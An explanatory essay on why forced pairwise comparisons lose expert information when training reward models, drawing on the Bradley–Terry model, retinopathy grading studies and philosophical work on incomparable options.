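# When pairwise comparison is the wrong question to put to an expert

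## What a forced choice between two answers records

Developers train and evaluate many AI systems by showing a person two answers to the same question and asking which is better. This is called a pairwise comparison, and it is a forced choice if the person may reply only "the first" or "the second". The method is popular partly because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written a good one themselves. But a forced choice records only which answer the person picked, and leaves out anything else they thought about the two.

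An 82-year-old man has just learned that he has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. He takes ibuprofen every day for his knees, and he asks what dose of the blood thinner apixaban he should take. Answer A recommends 5 milligrams twice a day and explains at length why people with his condition need the drug. Answer B recommends 2.5 milligrams twice a day and mostly covers the signs of bleeding and what to do after a missed dose.

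A physician who reads the two might have any of three reactions that a choice between A and B can't record. She might find A better on the reasons for treatment and B better on its dangers, and be unable to rank them, yet not consider them equal. She might think that neither answer should reach the patient, because both ignore the ibuprofen, which adds to the risk of bleeding. Or she might say that the choice depends on the patient's weight and kidney function, since the question gives only his age. The usual rule halves the dose for a patient who meets two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kilograms or less, and having a high level of creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function. He should take the lower dose if he weighs 55 kilograms, and the higher one if he weighs 75 kilograms and has healthy kidneys.

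Under a forced choice she clicks A or B anyway, and the dataset gains one more record of a win.

### From a click to a score

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, describes the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good example answers. They then collect pairwise comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

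The comparisons usually come from paid workers who follow long written instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, in which the worker holds a conversation with the model and must choose between two possible replies. The worker can also add notes and a general rating, but only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer are used in training.

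The reward model itself is typically a language model with one extra layer that turns its reading of an answer into a single number. It scores each answer separately, even though nobody ever gave it a score to learn from. The link between the scores and the clicks is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, now known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

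Here P is the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers to the same prompt, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to 1. In *Lecture 2* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature".

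Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probability to the choices people actually made. For each comparison it minimises the loss

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where r_chosen and r_rejected are the scores that the reward model currently gives to the winning and losing answers, and log is the natural logarithm. Developers average this loss over all the comparisons in the dataset. It is close to zero when the winner already scores far above the loser, and large when the model has them the wrong way round. A little calculus shows how each comparison acts on the scores. It pushes the winner's score up with a force of 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, and pushes the loser's score down with exactly the same force. No comparison pushes both scores up, or both down.

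### Two good answers and two dangerous ones

The label from a forced choice doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are dangerous. Suppose a reward model gives two good answers scores of 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that the judge will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Now suppose two other answers score −5 and −6, and both could injure the patient. The difference is again 1, so the predicted probability is the same. If the judge picks the higher-scoring answer, the loss is about 0.31 in both cases, and the gradient with respect to the scores is also the same.

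This holds for any shift in the scores. Adding a constant c to every score for one prompt leaves the difference unchanged, since (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B. The predicted probabilities and the loss therefore stay the same, however many comparisons the dataset contains. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the scores as determined only up to a constant shift. The constant can also differ between prompts, since people compare answers only within a prompt. The loss therefore does not measure whether an answer is good in absolute terms.

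A trained reward model produces a number for each answer. That number may well track quality to some extent, because the model starts from particular weights and uses the same weights for every prompt, but the comparisons did not determine its absolute level.

For the reinforcement learning stage this does less harm than one might expect. In the standard setup that Raheja and Pochhi describe, the best achievable model gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

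π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to that answer, r(x,y) is the answer's score, β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by the same amount, so the result does not change. Training will therefore favour the less dangerous of two dangerous answers, which is worth something. Lambert makes a similar point: a model can still learn from well-labelled comparisons in which every answer shown was wrong.

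The missing constant matters when someone wants to use the score as a standard, for instance to decide whether an answer may go to a patient at all. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* criticizes Bradley–Terry scores for reflecting relative preference rather than intrinsic quality, which makes it hard to set a trustworthy acceptance threshold. Comparisons can partly solve this if they include the right item. If the physician had also seen a third reply telling the man to call his clinic before taking anything, she could have preferred it to both A and B, and it would have scored higher. With only A and B to choose from, she can't show that she would prefer such a reply.

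### What a pile of comparisons contains

Collecting more forced choices on the same pair does not recover the expert's reasons. Pukdee and colleagues show that a set of comparisons encodes, for each prompt and pair of answers, the probability that one answer beats the other. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss brings the reward model's probabilities as close as possible to those in the data, with more weight on pairs that occur more often. Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the data exactly, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Training then gives the closest probabilities that scores can produce.

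If a hundred physicians judge the two apixaban answers and split evenly, the dataset records only a probability of 0.5. The answers get the same scores whether the physicians thought them equally good, rejected both and clicked at random, or split because half pictured a light patient and half a heavy one.

Even a clear majority is hard to interpret. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the label does not record which quality of an answer decided the choice, or how much it mattered. A physician who picked A for its dose and one who picked it for its explanation leave identical records. The reward model has to rely on patterns across many examples instead, and these can mislead. If a large share of the winning answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, the model may reward those qualities even on prompts where they had nothing to do with the choice.

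### The 2017 interface

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled learning from comparisons up to deep neural networks, using video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Judges watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and could choose either clip, "tie" or "can't tell". They typically took three to five seconds per pair. Most were contractors with no special expertise, who got a one- or two-sentence description of the task.

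The system stored a tie as a label split evenly between the two clips. The loss for such a label is −½ log P − ½ log(1 − P), which is lowest when P is 0.5, so training on a tie moves the two clips' scores closer together. The system did not store "can't tell" replies, so they had no effect on the reward model.

Contractors were instructed to press "tie" for clips that looked about the same and "can't tell" for clips they did not understand or found hard to evaluate. The Atari instructions added that they should keep "can't tell" to a minimum unless they were truly confused. The instructions for a robotics task, balancing a pendulum, warned of many ties in which the pendulum had fallen. The database therefore recorded a pair of failures in the same form as a pair of equal successes.

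This was probably a sensible design for its purpose. A contractor who cannot make sense of a one-second clip has little to teach the model, so discarding the reply loses almost no information. But the 2017 procedure would also have discarded the reply of a physician who understood both answers and still declined to rank them, even though her refusal may be informative.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their comparisons could not determine what constant to add to every learned reward, so they shifted the rewards to an average of zero. This fixes the middle of the scale, but it does not set a standard of acceptable performance.

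### Common practice in 2025 and 2026

Interfaces now vary a good deal, but the training signal is mostly the same. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps any ratings of individual answers separately. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. The one for Anthropic's early Claude models had eight points and no midpoint, so the worker had to favor one answer. Its developers still reduced the eight points to a binary signal before training the reward model.

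Graded replies also record how strongly the judge preferred the winner. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of 40,476 human comparisons, uses labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". Just over half of the comparisons come from specialist annotators in science and engineering, programming or languages other than English. The strength of a label may depend on more than the answers, though. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that annotators at one vendor gave strong verdicts more often than those at another, and suggests that the first vendor may have trained its staff, deliberately or not, to do so.

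Developers have tried to use the strength of a preference in training. For Llama 2, Meta's team subtracted a margin m inside the loss, making it −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), so that a stronger preference required a wider gap between the scores. The team dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it at scale, according to Lambert. A margin records only the difference between the two answers' ratings. In Lambert's example, ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3, and ratings of 4 and 1 would give the same margin.

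Developers often remove ties before training begins, although statisticians have extended the formula to cover them. TRL is a software library for training language models, and the *reward trainer* page of its documentation shows how to load a public set of human votes, filter out the ties and convert the rest into chosen and rejected answers. Ties can make up a large share of the votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines a public evaluation site where 18.7% of votes are ties and another 17.0% are "both are bad".

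A forced choice between two answers can fail to record an expert's judgement in three ways. She may find the answers incomparable, meaning that she neither ranks one above the other nor considers them equal. Both may fall below her acceptability threshold, the minimum quality she would accept. Or her preference may be conditional, holding only if some further fact about the case is true.

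## Where comparing works better than grading

Experts differ in how strictly they grade, and one expert may be stricter on some days than on others. A forced choice between two items can remove much of this variation, which is noise to someone who only wants to know which item is better or more severe.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He assumed that the strength of the impression a specimen makes on a judge varies from one look to the next. When the judge sees two specimens, she picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. She doesn't need to remember what a "7" on a scale looks like.

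If the impressions follow a bell curve, the share of times that A beats B shows how far apart the two specimens are:

S_A − S_B = x_AB · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2r·σ_A·σ_B)

Here S_A and S_B are the typical strengths of the two impressions, σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of their fluctuations, and r is the correlation between those fluctuations. The term x_AB is A's share of wins converted into standard deviations, so it is 0 if A wins half the time and 1 if A wins about 84% of the time.

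Thurstone noted that a judge in a generous mood sees more excellence in both specimens, which makes the correlation r positive. If both impressions fluctuate by the same amount σ, the square root equals σ√(2(1 − r)), which shrinks to zero as r approaches 1. A mood that lifts both impressions equally therefore adds no noise to the comparison. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse.

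Thurstone's simplest version sets r to zero and gives every specimen the same σ. In *Paired Comparison Methods*, a chapter on comparing exam standards, Bramley (2007) explains that replacing the bell curve with a logistic curve of nearly the same shape turns this version into the Bradley–Terry model. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for training reward models, is therefore closely related to a formula for scaling handwriting.

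### How a threshold cancels

A second argument for comparison comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements based on uncertain evidence. A yes-or-no answer depends on both how well a person can tell the cases apart and how much evidence they want before they say yes.

Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary people, Tim and John. Each looks at 1,000 objects and later has to pick them out from among 1,000 new ones. Tim says "old" to 900 of the old objects and 500 of the new ones, while John says it to 800 and 150. All the usual measures rate John's memory as better. But Tim says "old" at the slightest hint of familiarity. If he were as cautious as John, he would get 850 old objects right and only 100 new ones wrong, beating John on both counts. You can't tell this from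 the yes-or-no answers, so Brady and colleagues recommend showing people one old object and one new one, and asking which they saw before.

Suppose an object feels familiar to degree m, and a person says "old" whenever m is greater than a threshold c. Given two objects, the person picks the one with the larger m − c, and since (m₁ − c) − (m₂ − c) = m₁ − m₂, the threshold cancels out. For the same reason, comparisons can't reveal a constant shift in a reward model's scores. The subtraction works only if the person doesn't habitually favour the first or the second object.

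Suppose two doctors sort photographs of an eye disease into "normal", "intermediate" and "severe". Both perceive severity in the same way, on a scale from 1 to 9. Dr Lee calls an eye intermediate from 3 upwards and severe from 5 upwards, while Dr Novak's cut-points are 5 and 7. If one image has a severity of 4 and another has a severity of 6, Dr Lee calls them intermediate and severe, and Dr Novak calls them normal and intermediate. They disagree about both grades, but both would say that the second image is worse.

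Adding some noise doesn't change the result much. If each impression fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 1, Thurstone's formula gives each doctor a 92% chance of ordering the two images correctly. The chance is the same for both doctors because the cut-points don't appear in the formula.

### Plus disease

Ophthalmologists who examine premature infants face almost exactly this situation. Some of these infants develop retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the growing blood vessels in the retina that can blind them. In severe cases, the vessels at the back of the eye become abnormally wide and twisted, which is called plus disease. Doctors grade the vessels as normal, pre-plus or plus, and a grade of plus usually means that the baby needs treatment.

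In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) asked six experts to judge 34 images in two ways. Each expert had at least ten years of clinical experience with the disease and five publications on it. They agreed poorly when they sorted the images into the three categories. Weighted kappa between pairs of experts averaged 0.27 and ranged from 0.06 to 0.63. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, and it treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement.

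The experts also compared images two at a time. The researchers used each expert's choices to rank the images by severity with the Elo method, which chess federations use to rank players. The correlation between two experts' rankings averaged 0.84 and was never below 0.74.

Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement in a companion paper with the same main title, *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016). Eight experts classified two sets of images, and the researchers ordered the images by average grade. Each expert had their own cut-points for pre-plus and plus, and was consistently stricter or more lenient than the others. A statistical model with one effect for the image and one for the expert accounted for 82% of the variation in grades in one set and 66% in the other. Comparing images cancels out an expert's consistent strictness or leniency,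 but the model left about a third of the variation in the second set unexplained.

Cut-points can also move over time. Moleta, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in a third paper titled *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, had experts grade the same 34 images in 2007 and in 2016. The average grade was higher in 2016 for 30 of the images, so the later experts were diagnosing the disease at an earlier stage. The order of the images barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the two years. Moleta and colleagues derived that order from average grades, not from pairwise comparisons, so their result shows that experts' sense of order is stable and that grading can recover it.

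### Is it the comparing that helps?

The figures 0.27 and 0.84 are different statistics and would differ even if both described the same grades, so they don't show that experts are three times better at comparing than at grading.

Suppose, for example, that Dr Lee and Dr Novak grade nine images with severities from 1 to 9. Dr Lee calls two normal, two intermediate and five severe, while Dr Novak calls four normal, two intermediate and three severe. They agree on five of the nine images, and their kappa with the usual linear weights is 0.55. With the categories coded as 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between the same grades is 0.83. Kappa is lower because it penalises a constant difference in strictness, which correlation ignores. If the doctors compared the images instead, their orders would match perfectly, so comparing does add something, but much less than the gap between 0.55 and 1 suggests.

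Real grades show the same pattern. In *Evaluation of a novel retinopathy of prematurity severity scale applied by clinicians*, Campbell, Kim and colleagues had four ophthalmologists and one experienced non-physician rate 499 images from 1 to 9. They made no comparisons, yet the mean correlation between pairs of graders was 0.88, slightly higher than the 0.84 for comparisons in 2016. Their mean weighted kappa was 0.67. The researchers acknowledge that the five graders were collaborators and may have agreed more than strangers would.

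*Artificial Intelligence for Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2022) reports the same two statistics for 34 experts on the committee that maintains the international classification of the disease. The members graded 30 photographs for plus disease and also compared the photographs with one another. Pairs of members had a mean weighted kappa of 0.67 and a mean correlation of 0.88. The paper reports both statistics under the heading of image comparison but defines them as measures of agreement between the members' category labels. It is therefore weak evidence that comparing beats grading, although it looks like a repeat of the 2016 result with more experts and better agreement on category.

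A fairer test uses one statistic for both methods. In *Pairwise comparison versus Likert scale for biomedical image assessment*, readers judged the sharpness of ten versions of a chest X-ray that the researchers had blurred to different degrees, so the correct order was known. The researchers scored both methods with a concordance coefficient, which falls if a reader's numbers are consistently too high or too low. Comparisons scored a perfect 1.0, and ratings on a ten-point scale scored 0.83. When the researchers turned the ratings into ranks, the score rose to 0.99, so almost all of the gap came from how readers used the numbers, not from mistakes in ordering the images.

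Kalpathy-Cramer's team found something similar for plus disease, where the order of the images by the experts' average grades had a correlation of 0.92 with the order from their comparisons. Averaging works here because every expert graded every image, so a strict expert lowers all the averages by a similar amount.

Comparison has a clearer advantage when different judges see different items. If Dr Lee, the stricter grader, grades one half of a collection and Dr Novak the other, Dr Lee's half will look sicker than it is. Ranking afterwards won't separate her strictness from the severity of the disease unless both doctors grade some of the same images. A comparison cancels the judge's strictness within each pair, even if the judge sees no other pair. Bramley lists among the method's main strengths that it removes each judge's strictness and works when judges have seen only some of the items.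 Datasets of AI answers are often divided up like this, among many annotators who each see a small part.

The wider claim that people are better at comparing than at grading has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, found that education researchers usually support it by citing Thurstone or the psychologist Donald Laming. Laming did argue that all judgements are comparisons, but added that they are "little better than ordinal". Comparison exercises do tend to produce reliable rankings, with coefficients between 0.73 and 0.99 across 16 exercises. Kelly and colleagues point out that this may be partly because judges look at each piece of work many times, whereas only one or two people may read it in ordinary marking. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*,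 replied to the critique by summarising findings from a decade of research on the method.

### The decision to treat

Dr Lee would probably treat the baby whose image has a severity of 6, and Dr Novak would wait. Comparison data would not record this disagreement, but one of them still has to decide whether to treat the baby. Even a perfect ranking of every baby in the hospital would not show at what point in the ranking treatment should begin.

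Experts may agree more easily on order partly because ranking images doesn't require them to decide which babies need treatment. Campbell, Kim and colleagues observe that a diagnosis of plus disease implies that the baby needs treatment, while a "7" means only that the vessels look worse than a "6". They also cite evidence that some experts diagnose plus disease up to six times as often as others. An expert who labels an image is partly stating a view about when to treat, and that view can be right or wrong.

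Comparisons would also have hidden the shift towards earlier diagnosis between 2007 and 2016. If both groups of experts had only said which of two images was worse, their rankings would have matched. People who judge AI answers may raise their standards over time in the same way.

According to Bramley, British studies used comparisons to check whether different exam boards set the same standard, but their most serious weakness in practice was that they did not connect the resulting scale to the exams' marks. Researchers could detect a difference between two boards but could not say how far it should move a grade boundary.

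One remedy is to give judges a set of fixed examples to compare against. *P Score* (Binenbaum, Stahl and colleagues, 2024) presents a scale of nine reference photographs of increasingly abnormal vessels. Thirty ophthalmologists with expertise in the disease graded 150 images twice, a week apart, once with the three usual categories and once by choosing the closest photograph. Agreement, measured by the same coefficient both times, was 0.67 with the categories and 0.75 with the photographs. The gain is modest, but a score still means the same thing from one baby to the next. Binenbaum and colleagues do not yet intend the score to replace the diagnosis of plus disease in treatment decisions.

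Experts can also come to share cut-points. In Norway, all 15 ophthalmologists who make independent decisions about treating the disease graded 180 images (*ROP Variability Across Norway*, The Ophthalmologist, 2026). They varied little overall and disagreed mostly about images near the boundaries between categories. But on average they classified fewer images as pre-plus or plus than were classified that way in the American reference standard. So a group can agree closely on cut-points that differ from another group's.

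### When to ask for a comparison

Comparison works best when the judge is looking for more or less of a single quality. Thurstone wrote in *The Measurement of Psychological Value* that a measurement describes only one attribute of an object, and that anyone who ranks landscape pictures by merit tacitly assumes that they all fit on one line. The severity of plus disease comes close to this. When experts and non-experts compared a set of 100 images, the mean correlation between their rankings was 0.97. Still, Campbell, Kim and colleagues note that experts who reach different diagnoses often point to different features of the vessels.

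The two apixaban answers are further from the ideal because one is better on the reasons for treatment and the other on its dangers. Thurstone also warned that a group's choices can be pooled safely only if the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen. Physicians who care most about bleeding and those who care most about stroke would be split in this way.

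The judge's strictness also has to apply equally to both items. Campbell, Kim and colleagues review evidence that experts are more likely to see plus disease in a baby whose background makes severe disease more probable. If that expectation affects only one of two images, comparing them does not cancel it out. Likewise, a physician who is harsher on dosing errors than on poor explanations will carry that harshness into a comparison of two answers with different faults.

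Length matters too, because a judge can take in two photographs almost at once but has to remember one long text while reading the other. Bramley suggests that she may then fall back on an internal standard, which comparison was supposed to make unnecessary. Comparing long texts can still be quick. Kelly and colleagues cite a study in which judges took 33 seconds to compare two students' reports on experiments, against 51 seconds to mark one. But each report has to go through several comparisons, so comparing may not take less time overall.

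When these conditions hold, a strict physician and a lenient one who rank the answers the same way can teach a reward model the same thing. A comparison would be a good way to ask a physician which apixaban answer describes the signs of bleeding more clearly. But if she is asked whether either answer is safe to send, she needs to be able to reject both.

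## Equal, incomparable or undecided

A physician who hesitates between two answers may think they are equally good, may be unable to rank them, or may need another fact, a clearer question or a break. A forced choice doesn't record why she hesitated, but her answers to other questions can reveal it.

Standard economic theory has no place for the inability to rank. It assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, dispute this, and show that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness by watching what a person chooses. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, follow them in allowing four outcomes when an expert compares two options:

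- The first is better.
- The second is better.
- The two are equally good (indifference).
- None of the above holds (incomparability).

An indifferent person and an indecisive one may both express no preference between two options, but they should react differently to a third. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, explain this test, which Eliaz and Ok introduced. If two options are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other, and anything worse than one is also worse than the other. This doesn't have to hold for incomparable options. Someone may prefer a job at a slightly higher salary, yet be unable to rank it at either salary against a job in a different field.

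### Conflict and missing information

Drago and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reason an expert may fail to rank two options. She may see a real conflict between objectives, such as speed and safety in a self-driving car. Or the data may be incomplete, the request may be ambiguous, or her judgement may not be fully rational. They note that practical systems discard the sample without separating these cases, as the 2017 interface did with "can't tell".

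It is clearer to call an expert's options incomparable only if the conflict remains once she has the facts and understands the question. Otherwise she is undecided, and something could help her decide. A physician who lacks a creatinine result needs that result, and one on her sixtieth pair of the afternoon needs to stop for the day. If a physician is asked which answer is "better" and doesn't know whether that means safer or easier to follow, someone needs to reword the question. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that every comparison of value must be made in some respect. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she says that Mozart can't simply be better than Michelangelo, only better at something, such as creativity or chess.

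Even a judge with a single objective may be unable to tell which option serves it better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a judge who can't distinguish two options whose values differ by less than some threshold. She picks neither if she is allowed to say she can't tell, but if she has to pick, she will sometimes choose the worse one by mistake. The paper distinguishes this from incomparability, which requires more than one objective.

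### The small-improvement test

An oncologist is comparing two treatments for a patient with advanced cancer. Treatment L would give him 420 days of life on average, 40 of them in hospital. Treatment F would give him 330 days, 10 of them in hospital. The patient has told her that living longer and staying out of hospital both matter to him, and has asked her to recommend a treatment. She has all the test results but can't say that either treatment is better for him.

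To find out whether she thinks they are equal, improve one of them slightly. Let L+ be the same as L but with 38 days in hospital instead of 40. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, call the argument that follows the most influential one for the existence of such cases. It has three premises:

1. L is not better than F, and F is not better than L.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than F.

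L and F are therefore not equally good. If they were, anything better than L would also be better than F, and L+ would have been judged better than F.

The oncologist supplies the first premise when she declines to rank the two treatments. The second is hard to doubt, because L+ gives the same survival as L with two fewer days in hospital. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which she also has to supply, by considering L+ and F and finding that she is still torn. If L and F had been two brands of the same drug with the same results, two fewer days in hospital would have been enough for her to choose L+.

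The test can go wrong if the improvement is too small. Suppose the oncologist does value treatments on a single scale, where L is worth 100 points and F is worth 105, but she can't feel a difference of less than 10 points. She knows that L+ is better than L because she can see that it means two fewer days in hospital. If L+ is worth 102, she still can't separate it from F, so she appears to find the treatments incomparable when she is only insensitive to small differences. Using a larger improvement fixes this. Two treatments that she can't separate are at most 10 points apart, so a version of L that is more than 20 points better must be more than 10 points better than F, and she will notice. A careful tester would therefore first check that two fewer days in hospital is enough to sway her between treatments that she considers equal.

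The improvement shouldn't be too large either. If L required no time in hospital, she would surely choose it, but her choice wouldn't show whether the original treatments were equal.

### Scores that have to agree

Several scores can represent the oncologist's judgement, but a single score can't, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Suppose she values a treatment by its days of survival minus k times its days in hospital, but can't settle on a value of k between 1 and 5. If k is 1, a day in hospital counts as a day lost. If k is 5, she would give up five days of the patient's life to spare him one day in hospital.

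| Treatment | Days of survival | Days in hospital | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 420 | 40 | 380 | 220 |
| L+ | 420 | 38 | 382 | 230 |
| F | 330 | 10 | 320 | 280 |

L+ beats L on both scores, so it is better. L beats F on one score and loses on the other, so neither is better, and the same goes for L+ and F. She would be indifferent between two treatments only if they tied on both scores. If L required fewer than 28 days in hospital, it would beat F on both scores, and she could recommend it.

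The general version of this idea is an old one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of expected utility, conceded in 1944 that a person may not always be able to decide which of two options she prefers. They mentioned a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" that could handle this, but didn't develop it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out the details for lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes, as medical treatments are. They proved that there is a set U of utility functions such that

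p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

where p ≽ q means that lottery p is at least as good as lottery q, and E_p(u) is the average value of the utility function u if the person takes p. Each function in U scores outcomes in its own way, and a lottery counts as at least as good only if every function agrees.

The theorem assumes the usual axioms of expected utility except completeness. Preferences must be transitive, so if p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. They must satisfy independence, so mixing p and q with the same third lottery in the same proportions doesn't change their order. They must also be continuous, which roughly rules out sudden reversals when lotteries change by tiny amounts. Dubra and colleagues also assume that the set of possible outcomes is compact, a technical condition that any finite set meets.

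In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann had instead looked for a single utility function that agrees with every preference a person has and puts the incomparable options in some order. Dubra and colleagues object that one can't recover the person's preferences from such a function. For instance, L scores 340 and F scores 310 when k = 2, but L scores 260 and F scores 290 when k = 4. Both functions fit every preference the oncologist is willing to state, but they rank L and F in opposite orders, and she declined to compare those two.

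A reward model that gives each answer one number may reproduce all of an expert's firm judgements and still add rankings she never made. No one can tell from the numbers which rankings are hers.

### Is there a ranking she can't see?

Philosophers have argued for decades about how to explain such cases. The disagreement affects what a developer should do when an expert can't choose, because on some accounts she could choose if she tried harder.

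One view is that L is better, F is better, or the two are exactly equal, but the oncologist doesn't know which. Chang calls people who hold this view epistemicists. They ask how anyone could be sure of the first premise of the small-improvement argument. Comparing very different things is difficult, so perhaps the oncologist can reasonably report only that she is uncertain.

Chang replies with the example of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You taste both and find that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. You don't seem to be ignorant of anything here, since the question is only about how the drinks taste to you. She grants that most interesting comparisons aren't like this, and adds the case of a committee that has to decide which of two philosophers has shown more talent. The members read everything,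 consult widely, argue at length, and conclude that neither has shown more. Chang thinks their conclusion rests on positive evidence and not just on a failure to find a winner.

How far this reply extends to experts depends on what they are judging. A physician has no special authority over which dose of apixaban prevents more strokes, because that is a matter of fact. If she can't choose because she doesn't know the answer, the epistemicist is right about her. The oncologist already knows the expected results of both treatments, but she has no rate for trading days of life against days in hospital, and it is much less obvious that a correct rate exists for her to discover.

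Even if a correct rate existed, ignorance of it wouldn't fully explain her behaviour. Suppose she thought that k was equally likely to be 1 or 5. Averaging each treatment's two scores would then give 300 for L, 300 for F and 306 for L+. She still wouldn't know which treatment was better, but she would have a reason to choose L+ over F. An expert who can put odds on the possibilities should therefore choose the slightly improved option. If she doesn't, either she can't put odds on them or something other than ignorance is stopping her.

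In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable, or incomparable, which he used to mean the same thing, if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, another option that is better than one but not better than the other. On his view, if L and F are incomparable, it is false that L is better, false that F is better and false that they are equal, and there is nothing more to know about which is better.

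John Broome explains hard comparisons by saying that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and in the same way it may be neither true nor false that L is better than F. Broome also argued that this kind of vagueness rules out incomparability. According to Andersson and Herlitz, that argument depends on a principle that many philosophers find hard to accept. But the simpler suggestion, that hard comparisons are borderline cases, doesn't need that principle.

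Chang herself thinks that the two treatments can be compared, and that besides "better", "worse" and "equally good" there is a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Applied to the treatments, her argument starts with a version of L that gives the patient only 150 days of life, still with 40 in hospital. F is clearly better than this version, so the two can be compared. If survival then rises one day at a time to L's 420 days, surely no single day could make the pair incomparable. So L and F must be comparable, although neither is better and they aren't equal.

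Chang's argument has the form of a very old puzzle, in which adding one grain of sand never turns a few grains into a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that it relies on the vagueness of "comparable with", just as the puzzle relies on the vagueness of "heap". Chang anticipated this objection and argued that the phrase isn't vague, but Elson thinks her defence fails.

The puzzle also shows a weakness in the two-score model. If k ranges from exactly 1 to exactly 5, F is better than the reduced version of L when that version gives 360 days of survival or less, but at 361 days the oncologist can't rank them. No real expert has such a sharp boundary, so the limits on k are approximate.

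The mathematics is compatible with each of these accounts. The range of values for k could represent the oncologist's conflicting objectives, the acceptable ways of making "better" precise, or the candidates for a true value that she doesn't know. The difference matters to someone collecting her judgements because each account suggests a different response. More evidence or time might help if she doesn't know the true value, and a more precise question might help if "better" is vague. If Raz or Chang is right, she may have nothing left to find out, and asking her to think harder will only produce an arbitrary answer.

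### Someone has to treat the patient

One could object that these distinctions are unnecessary in practice, because the patient has to receive one treatment or the other and an AI system has to reply with something. On this view, if the oncologist prescribes F, she has shown that she prefers it.

She has shown that she was willing to prescribe it. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, notes that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly if we assume that preferences are complete, but that the problem is more complicated otherwise. Whether her preferences are complete is the point in dispute, so the prescription can't settle it. We can check by returning to the small improvement. If she prescribed F because she thought it better than L, a slightly worse F should make her hesitate and a slightly better F should make her more confident. If she would have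 prescribed either treatment in any of these cases, her choice didn't reflect a ranking.

She can also act sensibly without one. Andersson and Herlitz describe a rule from the economist Amartya Sen, under which a choice is rational as long as no available option is better. A treatment that gave the patient 300 days of life with 15 in hospital would fail, because F is better in both respects. L and F both pass, so the oncologist can choose either. Doctors make reasonable decisions of this kind every day. The claim that Drago and colleagues cite from Aumann, that forcing a decision on an expert who cannot choose violates her rationality, therefore goes too far.

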